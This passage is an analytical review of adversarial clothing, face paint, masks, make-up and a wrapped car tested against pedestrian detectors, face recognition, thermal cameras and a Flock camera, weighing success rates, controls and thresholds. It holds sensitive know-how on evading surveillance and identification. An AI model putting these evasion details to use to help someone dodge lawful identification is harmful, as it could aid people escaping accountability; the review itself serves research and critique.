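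The Leuven method has been re-tested more than any other early method, and its results vary just as widely. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, compared it with their own pattern on the Inria photographs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduced a pattern called TriPatch and used the same photographs. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, pasted patches onto objects of every kind in two general picture collections. The table gives the results for YOLOv5. A stronger attack has a higher success rate and leaves the detector with a lower average precision.

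| Re-test | Pictures | Measure | Leuven method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Waymo scenes | Success rate | 40.7% | 85.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | nuScenes scenes | Success rate | 15.5% | 96.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Argoverse 2 scenes | Success rate | 25.0% | 60.0% |
| Long and colleagues | Inria | Success rate | 31.4% | 49.9% |
| TriPatch | Inria | Average precision left | 13.4% | 6.2% |
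| Zhu, Zhou and colleagues | MS-COCO | Average precision left | 25.2% | 23.6% |
| Zhu, Zhou and colleagues | Pascal VOC | Average precision left | 18.6% | 19.2% |

In the two Inria tests, the Leuven method looks weak by one measure and very effective by the other. This may be partly because Long and colleagues had first trained their detector further on Inria pictures. In the test on Pascal VOC, the 2019 method did slightly better than the new one. The last two rows cover all classes of object, so they don't isolate the effect on people, but they do include controls. On MS-COCO, a plain white square left an average precision of 53.8%, more than twice what either computed pattern left.

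Cao and colleagues argue that average precision and the usual attack success rate overstate the danger to pedestrians. An adversarial pattern can make a detector split its box around a person into several smaller ones, or shrink it to the upper body. Both measures then count the person as missed because no box fits well enough. Cao and colleagues reason that a car would still slow down for a partly detected pedestrian. In some of their examples, average precision falls almost to zero even though the detector has marked every person in some way.

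The alternative measure counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them, and counts a picture as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The first rule makes success harder and the second makes it easier, so they partly cancel out. For a T-SEA pattern computed on YOLOv2, the average over seven driving collections was 40.0% by the usual success rate and 35.9% by the new measure. For one computed on YOLOv3, it rose from 46.2% to 50.6%. The argument for the stricter box rule is sensible, but the new measure doesn't separate that rule's effect from the effect of counting by picture.

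### Distance and light

The studies disagree about how far away adversarial patterns work. The TriPatch team filmed volunteers at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and describes 1.5 metres as typical of far-range surveillance. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, MotionPatch succeeded almost every time at 25 metres, while the older methods stayed below 70%. Long and colleagues report that their printed pattern worked on an ordinary camera up to 30 metres away and weakened beyond that. Hu and colleagues had found that their T-shirt lost most of its effect by 7 metres.

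Some of this disagreement comes from the cameras. A lens with a narrow field of view records as much detail at 30 metres as a wide-angle lens does from much closer, so distances in metres are hard to compare without knowing how large the person appears in the image. Long and colleagues also illustrate their limit with example frames but give no success rate for each distance. In a simulation, a detector may miss small, distant figures whatever they are wearing, and Wang and colleagues show no plain-clothes result at 25 metres for comparison.

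For cars, the size of the pedestrian in the image matters most. Cao and colleagues point out that researchers usually compute patterns on images about 600 pixels wide. The images in their seven driving datasets are 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide, and most pedestrians are small in the frame. The T-SEA pattern computed with YOLOv2 hid at least one pedestrian in 28% to 47% of these images, depending on the dataset.

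Light has a less predictable effect. Wang and colleagues filmed a pedestrian walking in their printed pattern. YOLOv5 detected the wearer in 7.5% of daytime frames and 25.4% of night frames, so the pattern was less effective in the dark. With every older pattern, YOLOv5 detected the wearer in more than 20% of daytime frames; for AdvReal, the figure was 94.1%. The most effective older pattern at night was T-SEA, with the wearer detected in 55.7% of frames.

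Detectors find fewer people at night regardless of clothing, and the main text gives no night detection rate for ordinary clothes. AdvReal is a rough substitute, because YOLOv5 found its wearer in 80.3% of night frames. Unless AdvReal's pattern made its wearer easier to detect, darkness alone can explain misses in at most a fifth of the frames, and the rest of MotionPatch's effect at night must come from its pattern.

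Huang and colleagues included ordinary clothes when they simulated weather and darkness. The detector missed 5.6% of people in ordinary clothes on a sunny day and 30.6% on a clear night. With five versions of the team's pattern, it missed 29% to 46% by day and 54% to 79% at night. The strongest version in each case therefore hid about 43% of the people the detector would otherwise have found by day, and about 70% at night. Darkness helped the pattern in this simulation but weakened it in the filmed test. The filmed scene was extremely dark, so the camera may not have captured the printed colours clearly enough, though neither team tested this. In simulated fog, the detector missed 26.4% of people in ordinary clothes, close to the figure for night.

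### Movement and viewing angle

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, a paper from November 2025, argues that earlier attacks target still frames and don't keep a moving wearer hidden. The averages from Wang and colleagues only partly support this. Their virtual pedestrians walked, ran, hopped and leapt. The Leuven method succeeded in 35% of cases with walking figures, 38% with running ones and 48% with figures that switched between the two. All 15 methods did best on this mixed sequence. MotionPatch succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases, well above the rest, but the older patterns' success rates did not drop sharply when the figures moved faster.

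Huang and colleagues measured how long a wearer stays hidden at a stretch, which these averages don't show. They used a simulated road crossing with a camera 4.5 metres above the ground. With their pattern, the longest run of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the person was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29.

They then tested four trackers. With DeepSORT, which relies on a detector's boxes, the longest gap grew from 10 frames with ordinary clothes to 74 with adversarial clothes, or about three seconds at 25 frames per second. With ByteTrack, which also uses low-scoring boxes, it grew from 8 to 47. With QDTrack, which compares people's appearance across frames, it was 13 frames in both cases. SiamRPN++ follows a marked part of the picture without a person detector, and its longest gap grew only from 6 frames to 8. The same garment could therefore hide a person from one surveillance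 system for a few seconds but have little effect on another.

Viewing angle matters less when the pattern covers the whole garment. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% in filmed tests at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Long and colleagues put their pattern in the middle of a T-shirt and found that it worked within an angle of 35 degrees.

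In simulation, the pattern by Huang and colleagues dropped to about 57% when the camera looked almost straight down, where the head and shoulders hide most of the print. The older texture by Hu and colleagues stayed above 75%, so the newer pattern's lead at lower angles does not extend to ceiling cameras.

### Clothing against thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation, in which printed colours hardly show, so a shirt that hides its wearer from an ordinary camera is of little use against a thermal one. Some designers add materials that make parts of the clothing look colder or warmer than the body. The clothing in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) contains insulating squares that a thermal camera records as black. Against YOLOv9, this clothing succeeded in 80.1% of cases indoors and 76.9% outdoors.

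Many detectors combine visible-light and thermal images, partly because thermal cameras work in low light. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a shirt and trousers from printed fabric and thin metal film to attack such systems. Five volunteers wore them indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. The team filmed 116 videos and took one pair of images per second, 5,220 pairs in all. Images a second apart are less repetitive than consecutive frames, so the large number is stronger evidence here than in the early T-shirt tests.

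In digital tests, the computed clothing hid its wearer in 99.6% of cases on average. On film, the average was 71.0%, ranging from 61% to 79% depending on the detector. However, the detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9% to 20% of the filmed pictures, compared with less than 1% of the digital ones. Clothes with a random pattern did no better than ordinary ones. On film, the computed clothing therefore hid about 66% of the people the detectors would otherwise have found. This is still a strong result, and one of the better-controlled among the newer studies.

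How a system combines its visible and thermal cameras strongly affects whether a pattern transfers to it. The researchers computed clothing patterns for three detectors that merge the visible and thermal pictures at different stages. None of the three patterns succeeded in more than 1% of cases against a pair of YOLOv11 detectors that handled the two pictures separately. A pattern computed for all four systems together succeeded in 76% to 99% of cases against four other systems. The main paper gives these transfer results for digital tests only.

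The garment by Long and colleagues looks like a plain black T-shirt until its wearer switches on heating pads. Within 50 seconds, the dye turns transparent and reveals a printed pattern, while the warm pads disrupt the thermal image. The team reports a success rate above 80% in real surveillance scenes, but in its digital tests on Inria the visible pattern reached only 38% to 54%, depending on the detector. Printed patterns almost always do worse than digital ones, so a gain of this size would need an explanation. The paper supports its claim mainly with example pictures from a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. When Wang and colleagues re-tested the visible pattern against YOLOv5, it reached 52% on Waymo but only 25% on nuScenes and 27% on Argoverse 2. Long also worked on that study.

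### Who wore the clothes

In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined seven studies that tested adversarial clothing, caps or glasses on people, including those of the Leuven board, the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues and the Maryland pullover. They could not establish how many people took part in the Leuven study. The other six studies had between one and ten participants. Four of the seven reported nothing about who the participants were, and only one gave their age, gender and race.

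Albert and colleagues wrote to the researchers for details and learned that many had tested the items on themselves, friends or coworkers. None of the seven papers discussed consent or approval by an ethics committee. Albert and colleagues also objected to the word "real-world" for tests that were often little more than demonstrations. They were worried because several of them had heard from activists who wanted to use such techniques in dangerous situations.

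The critics had chosen the seven studies partly for their press coverage, so the seven are not a fair sample of the field. They argued that nobody could know whether a pattern works differently on different people, because the studies hardly varied the wearers' height, weight or build, or the way they wore the clothes. Such differences could well matter for a print that stretches over a body. The critics recommended a wider range of participants, tests from the front, side and back, and a clear statement of each study's limits.

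Recent studies have adopted part of this advice. Tests from all sides have become common, and several teams now include plain or random patterns as controls. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues state that an ethics committee approved their work and that five volunteers took part. Five is still a small sample. If the clothing worked equally well on four volunteers but failed completely on the fifth, that one failure would lower the average by a fifth. The main paper also doesn't report the volunteers' ages, heights or builds, so readers can't judge whom the result applies to.

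The other filmed tests give less detail about the wearers. Wang and colleagues describe "a walking pedestrian" without saying how many people they filmed, and Long and colleagues don't give the number of wearers either. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues present their physical tests as a set of pictures. Hu and colleagues had reported the number, sex and ages of their three wearers in 2022, so reporting has not steadily improved since the critique.

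The TriPatch team ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles, but did not describe its volunteers. In the trials it counted, nobody stood more than 1.5 metres from the camera. Even if all 20 trials at one setting were independent, a success rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The paper nevertheless concludes that its patches are "effectively rendering persons invisible to detection systems in real-world physical environments".

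## Experiments on face recognition

A patterned shirt leaves the face in view, so a pattern meant to defeat face recognition has to be on or near the face. Researchers tried this with a pair of glasses three years before the Leuven board.

### Printed spectacle frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, computed coloured patterns for thick spectacle frames, printed them on paper and fixed them to real frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. Three team members wore them. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The team took 30 to 50 photographs for each attempt.

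The software sorted each photograph into one of a fixed set of people, whereas most current face recognition compares a new face with stored ones. In one version, the set contained ten people (the three wearers, two colleagues and five celebrities). In the other, it contained 143 (the three wearers and 140 celebrities). The team had trained both versions, starting from a published network, and had full access to them.

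A dodge succeeded if the software identified the wearer as anyone else, and an impersonation succeeded if it identified the wearer as a specific person the team had picked at random. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attempt worked. The last column counts an impersonation only if the software's confidence score also passed a threshold, set so that false matches were absent or very rare.

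| Wearer | People known to the software | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C needed larger frames to fool the ten-person version, because the standard ones failed in every photograph. Sharif and colleagues suspected the reason was that he was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training pictures, so the software had learned to associate glasses with him. If so, any glasses might have pushed the software towards identifying the wearer as C, which may also have helped wearer B reach 88% when impersonating him. The team reports no photographs of the wearers in plain frames, so how much the computed pattern contributed is unknown.

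The study also tested Face++, a commercial service whose inner workings the team did not know. The team gave Face++ photographs of the same ten people, then submitted pictures with glasses added by computer. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after 25 to 134 queries on average. Nobody printed these glasses or wore them in front of a camera. The team did not pursue dodging further because randomly coloured glasses worked at once on several pictures, an early sign that some recognition software fails even without a computed pattern.

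### A sticker on a hat

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked ArcFace, then the best publicly available face recognition network and still the basis of many systems. Using full access to the network, they computed a rectangular colour sticker for each wearer and put it on the front of a knitted hat. The main result is based on one photograph of each of ten people, aged 5 to 36, wearing the sticker, taken from the front in even light.

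Komkov and Petiushko compared each photograph with one of the same person in the same hat without the sticker. In most cases, the sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's stored picture by more than 0.5. The two smallest drops were for the two youngest children, whose similarity was lower to begin with. The researchers gave no success rate because ArcFace's threshold can reasonably lie anywhere between 0.328 and 0.823, depending on its use. However, nine of the ten wearers had a similarity below 0.2 with the sticker, so they would have gone unrecognised at any threshold in that range.

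Four of the wearers posed again with their heads tilted or turned and under different lighting. Their similarity scores rose somewhat, though the stickers still had an effect. The stickers lowered similarity less on other recognition networks. The team also photographed everyone with a blank white sticker, but used those pictures only to work out how the sticker sits on the hat. The paper gives no similarity scores for them, so the experiment controls for wearing the hat but not for covering the forehead.

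### Masks and make-up in a corridor

Two studies from Ben-Gurion University in Israel used video of people walking instead of posed photographs. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) printed a single pattern for all wearers on a fabric face mask, which would have attracted little notice during the pandemic. Fifteen women and fifteen men each walked along a corridor seven times in view of a security camera, once bare-faced and once in each of six different masks.

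The software was an ArcFace network with a match threshold of 0.38. It recognised people in 74.8% of the frames when they were bare-faced, in 53.0% when they wore a blue disposable mask and in 5.7% when they wore the computed one. The team had full access to this network, but when it later ran the same faces through networks it had not used to compute the masks, the effect was similar.

The computed pattern looks rather like the lower half of a face, so Zolfi and colleagues also tested masks printed with another person's ordinary mouth and chin, one male and one female. With these masks, recognition fell to about 30% of frames. Compared with the blue mask, this was about half the drop that the computed mask produced.

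The results look different when counted per person. The system counted a person as identified only if it recognised them in at least seven of ten successive frames. By that rule, the computed fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 participants, while no other mask hid more than five. The masks with an ordinary printed face prevented recognition in most frames, yet the system still identified at least 25 of their 30 wearers.

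Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, used only cosmetics in everyday colours, whereas CV Dazzle, an earlier privacy project, had relied on conspicuous make-up and hairstyles. Guetta and colleagues computed where make-up would most disturb FaceNet, the older recogniser, and a make-up artist applied it. They then tested it on ArcFace, which they had not used for the computation. Ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28 walked along a corridor with two cameras. All were on the system's watch-list, along with the several thousand people in a standard collection of face photographs.

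ArcFace recognised the participants in 47.6% of frames without make-up, 33.7% with random make-up and 1.2% with the computed make-up. The random make-up was at least as heavy as the computed make-up, which makes it a good control. When the random make-up was applied to the digital portraits, ArcFace still recognised everybody.

### Newer patterns and newer software

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, which used face paint. The researchers computed stripes and chevrons meant to hinder recognition of any face and painted them on 20 people of varied ethnic background. They took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, and ran them through ten recognition networks. Without paint, the networks correctly matched an average of 99.5% of pairs of photographs of the same person. This fell to 94.9% with a random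 pattern and 80.2% with the strongest computed pattern.

The networks varied widely around that average. With the strongest pattern, two versions of FaceNet matched only 49% and 55% of the pairs. Three transformers, a newer type of network, matched between 91% and 94%, and a large network of the ArcFace family matched 95%. The team had first tried the same pattern on pictures in which an image generator had painted the faces, where the average was only 26%. The computer test therefore ranked the patterns and networks roughly correctly but greatly exaggerated the effect.

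Bold chevrons of face paint barely affected a large ArcFace-type network, while discreet make-up made another network fail almost completely. Differences between the studies may help explain this. Guetta and colleagues tailored the make-up to each face, whereas everybody in the paint study wore the same design. For the paint study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues took all the photographs of a person on the same day, in high quality and consistent light, which makes recognition easy. The make-up study used video from a corridor, where ArcFace missed even bare faces in more than half of the frames, so a smaller effect was enough to push a face below the threshold.

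Several of the painted participants also reported that their phones would no longer unlock. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phone makers set strict thresholds because letting in a stranger is worse than making the owner try again. The reports are anecdotal, with no count or control, but the explanation is plausible.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report stronger results with a printed grey patch on the forehead. They computed the patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores. They filmed ten people walking towards a camera, indoors and in daylight. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

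A misidentification in this test means that a stranger in a large photo collection scored higher than the wearer's own reference pictures, whether or not the stranger's score passed a threshold. An operator who checks a list of the best candidates might therefore still find the wearer in second or third place.

The team did not film anyone wearing a plain patch, but its digital tests included controls. A plain rectangle on the forehead hid 2.3% of people from ArcFace and 15.9% from FaceNet. A piece of another person's forehead hid 5.7% from ArcFace and 68.2% from FaceNet. The computed patch hid 80.7% from ArcFace and 86.4% from FaceNet. FaceNet evidently usually fails when part of another person's forehead covers the wearer's, so its high figures are weak evidence that the computed pattern matters, and the ArcFace result is better evidence.

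Only one of the recent studies used a commercial camera. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patterns on a smartphone that the user held near the mouth. They computed the patterns on three public networks, without access to the camera's software. Five volunteers each tried five personal patterns five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. The camera failed to identify the right person in 56% of trials with one version of their method and 48% with the other. With three older methods, including the one by Zolfi and colleagues, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials.

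The older methods serve as a rough control for the effect of holding a phone in front of the mouth, though they may have had some effect themselves. Leonenkova and colleagues state that the camera still recognised people behind a blank or randomly patterned screen, but they give no figures. They also don't name the camera, so the quality of its software is unknown. The 28% for the mask pattern is not a fair re-test of the original mask, because a phone covers much less of the face.

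The computed patterns therefore still work on some software in use in 2026, but the strongest networks in the paint study recognised more than nine in ten painted pairs. Leonenkova and colleagues also tried their patterns on Face++, which gave similarity scores of 0.76 and 0.78 between the plain and altered pictures, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the older methods. They give no threshold for the service, so these scores don't show whether it would have failed to match the person.

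### Why impersonation is harder

Suppose the software gives a woman's bare face a similarity of 0.70 to her own stored picture and 0.05 to a stranger's. With the threshold of 0.38 from the mask study, she has to lower her own score by slightly more than 0.32 to avoid being recognized, or raise her similarity to the stranger's picture by 0.33 to pass for the stranger.

The two distances are about the same, but a dodge can move the numbers that describe her face in any direction that worsens the match with her own picture. An impersonation has to move them towards the stored numbers of one person.

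A stricter threshold widens the gap in difficulty between dodging and impersonation. At 0.60, she can dodge by lowering her own match score by just over 0.10, but to impersonate the stranger she must raise her score against the stranger by 0.55. Operators of locked doors choose strict thresholds to make impersonation harder.

| | Score at the start | Change needed at 0.38 | Change needed at 0.60 |
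|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging (own picture) | 0.70 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Impersonation (stranger's picture) | 0.05 | +0.33 | +0.55 |

In the digital tests by Zolfi and colleagues, the computed mask lowered the average similarity to the wearer's own pictures from about 0.7 to about 0.1, far more than is needed to avoid recognition. In the hat experiment, the closest of 1,000 strangers nearly always scored higher than the wearer. This isn't enough for impersonation, because the stranger's score must also reach the software's threshold. If the wearer scores 0.15 and the closest stranger 0.25, software with a threshold of 0.38 returns no name.

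An impersonator may only have to succeed once. Sharif and colleagues point out that a success rate of about one in six could be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 16% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed in 58% of cases. With the threshold, however, the same two wearers had a success rate of 0%, so repeated attempts would not have helped them. Someone dodging a surveillance camera needs the pattern to keep working for as long as their face is in view.

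### Ordinary masks and sunglasses

Scarves and medical masks also make recognition harder by hiding part of the face. To measure this, NIST (2020) tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million pictures of a million people. It digitally added masks to border-crossing photographs and compared these with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. Masks affected some algorithms far more than others. According to slides by NIST (2020), one algorithm failed to match 0.4% of people without a mask and 2.4% with one, while another's failure rate rose from 1% to 43%.

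Developers then adapted their software, and some cut their error rates on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten, according to NIST. The average improvement was only about a quarter, as reported in Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. Sunglasses also lower accuracy in database searches, but *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that error rates drop substantially when the training pictures include more people in sunglasses.

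A plain covering makes the software less likely to match a face to its owner but no more likely to match it to anyone else, so it helps only with dodging. In the tests on older algorithms, NIST found slightly fewer false matches with masks than without.

Three of the studies with people in front of a camera also tested a similar covering without a computed pattern, as a control. The table shows the share of frames (for the mask and make-up) or photograph pairs (for the paint) in which the software recognised the wearer. The last column shows how much the computed pattern reduced recognition relative to the control.

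| Study | Bare face | Plain control | Computed pattern | Removed by the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfi and colleagues, mask | 74.8% | 53.0% (blue mask) | 5.7% | 89% |
| Guetta and colleagues, make-up | 47.6% | 33.7% (random make-up) | 1.2% | 96% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, paint | 99.5% | 94.9% (random pattern) | 80.2% | 15% |

In the two corridor studies, plain covering prevented 29% of the recognitions, and the computed pattern prevented nearly all of the rest. In the paint study, both effects were small. The computed pattern had a real effect in all three studies, but the size of that effect varied far more than the effect of plain covering.

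Somebody who wants privacy could also cover more of the face instead of wearing a computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that in most situations this would be simpler and give stronger anonymity. They see face paint as a way to raise the cost of mass surveillance, not to become fully anonymous.

### Checks for a live face

Phones and door terminals often combine recognition with liveness detection, which checks whether the camera faces a living person rather than a photograph, screen or mask. The check can use the camera picture or other sensors. The one in *UiAs* (2026) sends radio waves and sound at the face and analyses the reflections, without using the picture. According to *UiAs*, an impostor therefore has to pass the liveness check and also match the right person.

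Sharif and colleagues noted that liveness detection largely stops older attacks that use a photograph or three-dimensional mask of somebody's face. A person wearing printed spectacles or make-up still presents a living, mostly uncovered face and might well pass, but this is an inference. The systems in the spectacle, hat, mask, make-up and forehead-patch experiments went straight from finding a face to recognising it, and none of the papers reports a liveness check. The commercial camera may have had one, but Leonenkova and colleagues say they did not test the manufacturer's defences.

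Liveness checks can fail against other objects. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes computed three-dimensional pieces that researchers print and fix to the face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say these pieces can get past both recognition and checks for fakes, but require special equipment and a precise fit. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports that a reflection placed between face and camera can defeat recognition and such checks at the same time. Some deceptions need no computed pattern. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that skilled make-up can be enough to pass for another person.

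The check for fake faces hardly matters for dodging. A person who fails it at a door stays outside, just as they would if the software did not recognise them. Someone who only wants to walk past a camera without being identified loses nothing if the system rejects their face as fake, unless the rejection alerts a guard.

### From a corridor to a crowd

Police and venue operators use watch-lists to search for a few people among many passers-by. The corridor studies come closest to this, and with 30 and 20 participants, they also partly address Albert and colleagues' criticism of tests on one or two people. But each participant walked alone past one or two cameras in a building the researchers had chosen.

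The match threshold that Zolfi and colleagues used is one obstacle to applying their results to a crowd. They chose it so that 1% of comparisons between different people would produce a false match. With a watch-list of 1,000 names, an innocent passer-by would match about ten of them in an average frame. The rule of seven frames in ten would remove some of these false alarms, but a real operator would probably also need a much stricter threshold. A stricter threshold would make dodging easier than it was in the corridor, with or without a pattern.

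A system that raised an alarm after a single matching frame, however, would catch many people whom the seven-frame rule let through, though it would also raise more false alarms. At ten frames per second, the rate in the make-up study, a ten-second walk produces 100 frames. If each frame had an independent 5.7% chance of a match, as with the computed mask, at least one match would be almost certain. With the make-up's 1.2%, the probability would be about 70%. The true probabilities are lower because successive frames resemble each other. Someone who passes several cameras in a day gives the software many more chances to find a match.

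The size of the database also matters. In an early evaluation by NIST, the best algorithm ranked the right person first in about 92% of searches among 1.6 million criminal records, and each tenfold increase in the number of records lowered this rate by about the same number of percentage points. Algorithms have become far more accurate since, but a larger database still contains more strangers whose photos may score higher than the right person's when a pattern has made the face less recognisable. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore expect their paint to work better against very large databases, though they did not test this. Neither they nor the other teams searched a commercial service's database, but the US research organisation MITRE did so in a separate test.

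The experiments also leave out the people who watch the screens. Guetta and colleagues call their make-up inconspicuous, and Sharif and colleagues argued the same about their spectacles, but neither team asked observers whether they noticed anything. A guard who sees chevrons on a face, or a phone held in front of a mouth, can become suspicious without the software.

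## Tests against surveillance cameras and recognition services in use

Camera makers and police forces rarely reveal which software their cameras run. Researchers can test a public detector on thousands of frames and read every score, but a person who walks past a shop's camera usually can't find out whether the software detected them. Tests on systems in use are therefore few and small, and most of the 2026 results were reported in conference talks and the press. Many of these results concern noRecognition, a project by the American security specialist Bill Swearingen.

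### Thirty-one million tests in software

Swearingen designs clothing patterns to confuse person detection, face detection and face recognition, as Wilmore (2026) reported in *No Recognition*. Swearingen presented the work in August 2026 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas.

Most press reports mention about 31 million tests. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) puts the number at 31.7 million and specifies that the tests were digital. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), a computer model draws a pattern in such a test, and detection software examines an object covered with it. If the software still identifies the object, the model changes the pattern and tries again. The 31 million therefore counts attempts in a search, and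 a pattern found after that many attempts can still fail on most cameras.

A long search also increases the role of luck, because among millions of candidates, some will score well on a given set of test pictures by chance. The usual remedy is to score the patterns again on people whose pictures were not used in the search. noRecognition does this, according to *DarkCogswell*, a post on the amateur radio blog hamradio.my that describes the project under its other name. This removes most of the problem, but some of it returns if Swearingen uses the second set of scores to choose the best pattern.

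The blog lists the 11 models tested: five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition networks, ArcFace and FaceNet. Several are related, which limits the variety. Three of the person detectors belong to the YOLO family and the other two to SSD, another family of fast detectors. Two of the face detectors are versions of the same network. None of the person detectors is a transformer or a vision-language model, the two designs on which Wang and colleagues' YOLOv5 pattern lost most of its effect.

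Swearingen told reporters that his patterns can defeat all 11 models. He clarified to Fast Company Middle East that he has beaten each model individually and is still looking for one pattern that works on many at once. A person who walks through a city in one shirt needs such a pattern, and Hu and colleagues' shirts showed that success against one detector does not guarantee success against another.

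"Defeat" can also mean several things. The blog distinguishes patterns that remove the box around a person from patterns that move the box or make face recognition return the wrong identity. A camera can still raise an alarm if the box is slightly out of place.

One of the five person detectors, a version of YOLOv5, comes from a commercial camera in service. In simulation, garments that covered the whole body made this detector miss the wearer in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%, according to hamradio.my. The figure for the public YOLOv5 was 90%. If the same patterns produced both results, a test on the public version overstates the effect on a camera that runs a related version.

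If the 240 trials are independent, chance could move the 61.7% by about six percentage points either way. The uncertainty is larger if the trials show a few simulated people in many poses, and the blog does not give the number of people. It describes a rule that scores each pattern by its worst camera angle, but does not state whether the 61.7% was calculated that way.

The camera also runs YOLOv5, a detector from 2020 that is old by research standards. Several of the re-tests in which old patterns failed used detectors from 2023 or later, so they may understate how well a pattern works against a camera installed years ago. The wearer would still need a pattern that works on that particular version.

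### A black garment for comparison

noRecognition compares each pattern with a solid black garment that covers the same area. It subtracts the black garment's miss rate from the pattern's to separate the effect of the print from the effect of covering the body.

The blog explains the method with an example in which the detector misses 65 of 100 people in the patterned garment and 10 of 100 in the black one. The pattern then accounts for 65 − 10 = 55 percentage points. This means it hid about 61% of the 90 people whom the detector found in black.

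The 61.7% for the commercial camera's detector is an upper limit on what the printed pattern contributed, because the blog gives no result with the black garment to subtract. If black clothing caused 10% of people to go undetected there too, the pattern's own effect would be about 52 percentage points. If it caused 30%, the effect would be about 32 points. Both rates are plausible, given how much a plain grey rectangle achieved in Wu and colleagues' digital tests.

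The blog treats any positive difference as proof that a pattern works. This standard is too lenient because, with 240 trials per garment, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points.

In daylight, comparing the pattern with black clothes may also overstate its effect, because detectors are trained on many images of people in dark clothes and few of people in garish prints. Part of the 55 points in the example could therefore come from the garment being unusual. A shirt in random colours or an upside-down copy of the pattern would test for that, and both have hidden few people in earlier studies. At night the comparison may understate the effect, because black clothes make a person hard to see and so could raise the miss rate that is subtracted.

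### A patterned car and a Flock camera

In the project's first public test, on 7 August 2026 during DEF CON, Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a printed wrap and drove it past a Flock camera. US police use Flock's cameras to photograph passing vehicles and check their number plates against databases. The camera recorded the Yaris, but its detection software logged nothing, according to *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026). Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective, although the wheels had been a challenge. The wrap left the number plate uncovered because obscuring a plate is illegal.

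Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) pointed out that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Even if every detail is right, one success is weak evidence, because a wrap that works only half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single test.

The result looked less impressive in the video. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said that the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car with its bodywork wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the team covered the windows as well, the camera did not trigger.

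The August reports do not mention covered windows. They may describe the same successful pass and leave out the earlier failures, in which case the accounts agree. Even so, their readers would have expected a wrap on the bodywork to be enough.

Covering the windows makes the result hard to interpret. The pattern may have needed more area, but a car without visible windows also looks less like a car, so plain vinyl over the glass might have lowered the score just as much. Repeating the drive with the same surfaces wrapped in solid black, the control the project used for clothing, would separate the two explanations, but Carscoops does not report such a test.

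The wrap's success also depends on the detection threshold. At 75%, the wrap has to lower the camera's confidence by little more than 15 percentage points, and a car that scores 74% counts as undetected even though the software still rates it as probably a vehicle. The Leuven team counted a person as detected at any score above 40%. Nobody has published the Yaris's score on its successful pass, so it is unclear whether the wrap would work at a lower threshold. Flock could lower the threshold, but its cameras would then take more pictures of things that are not cars.

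Even when a wrap works, people can still see the car in the footage. Carscoops noted in August that Flock advertises that its software can describe a vehicle by make, model, colour, damage and decals as well as by its plate. If nine cameras missed the wrapped car and a tenth detected it, the car would be unusually easy to search for, because hardly any other car looks like it.

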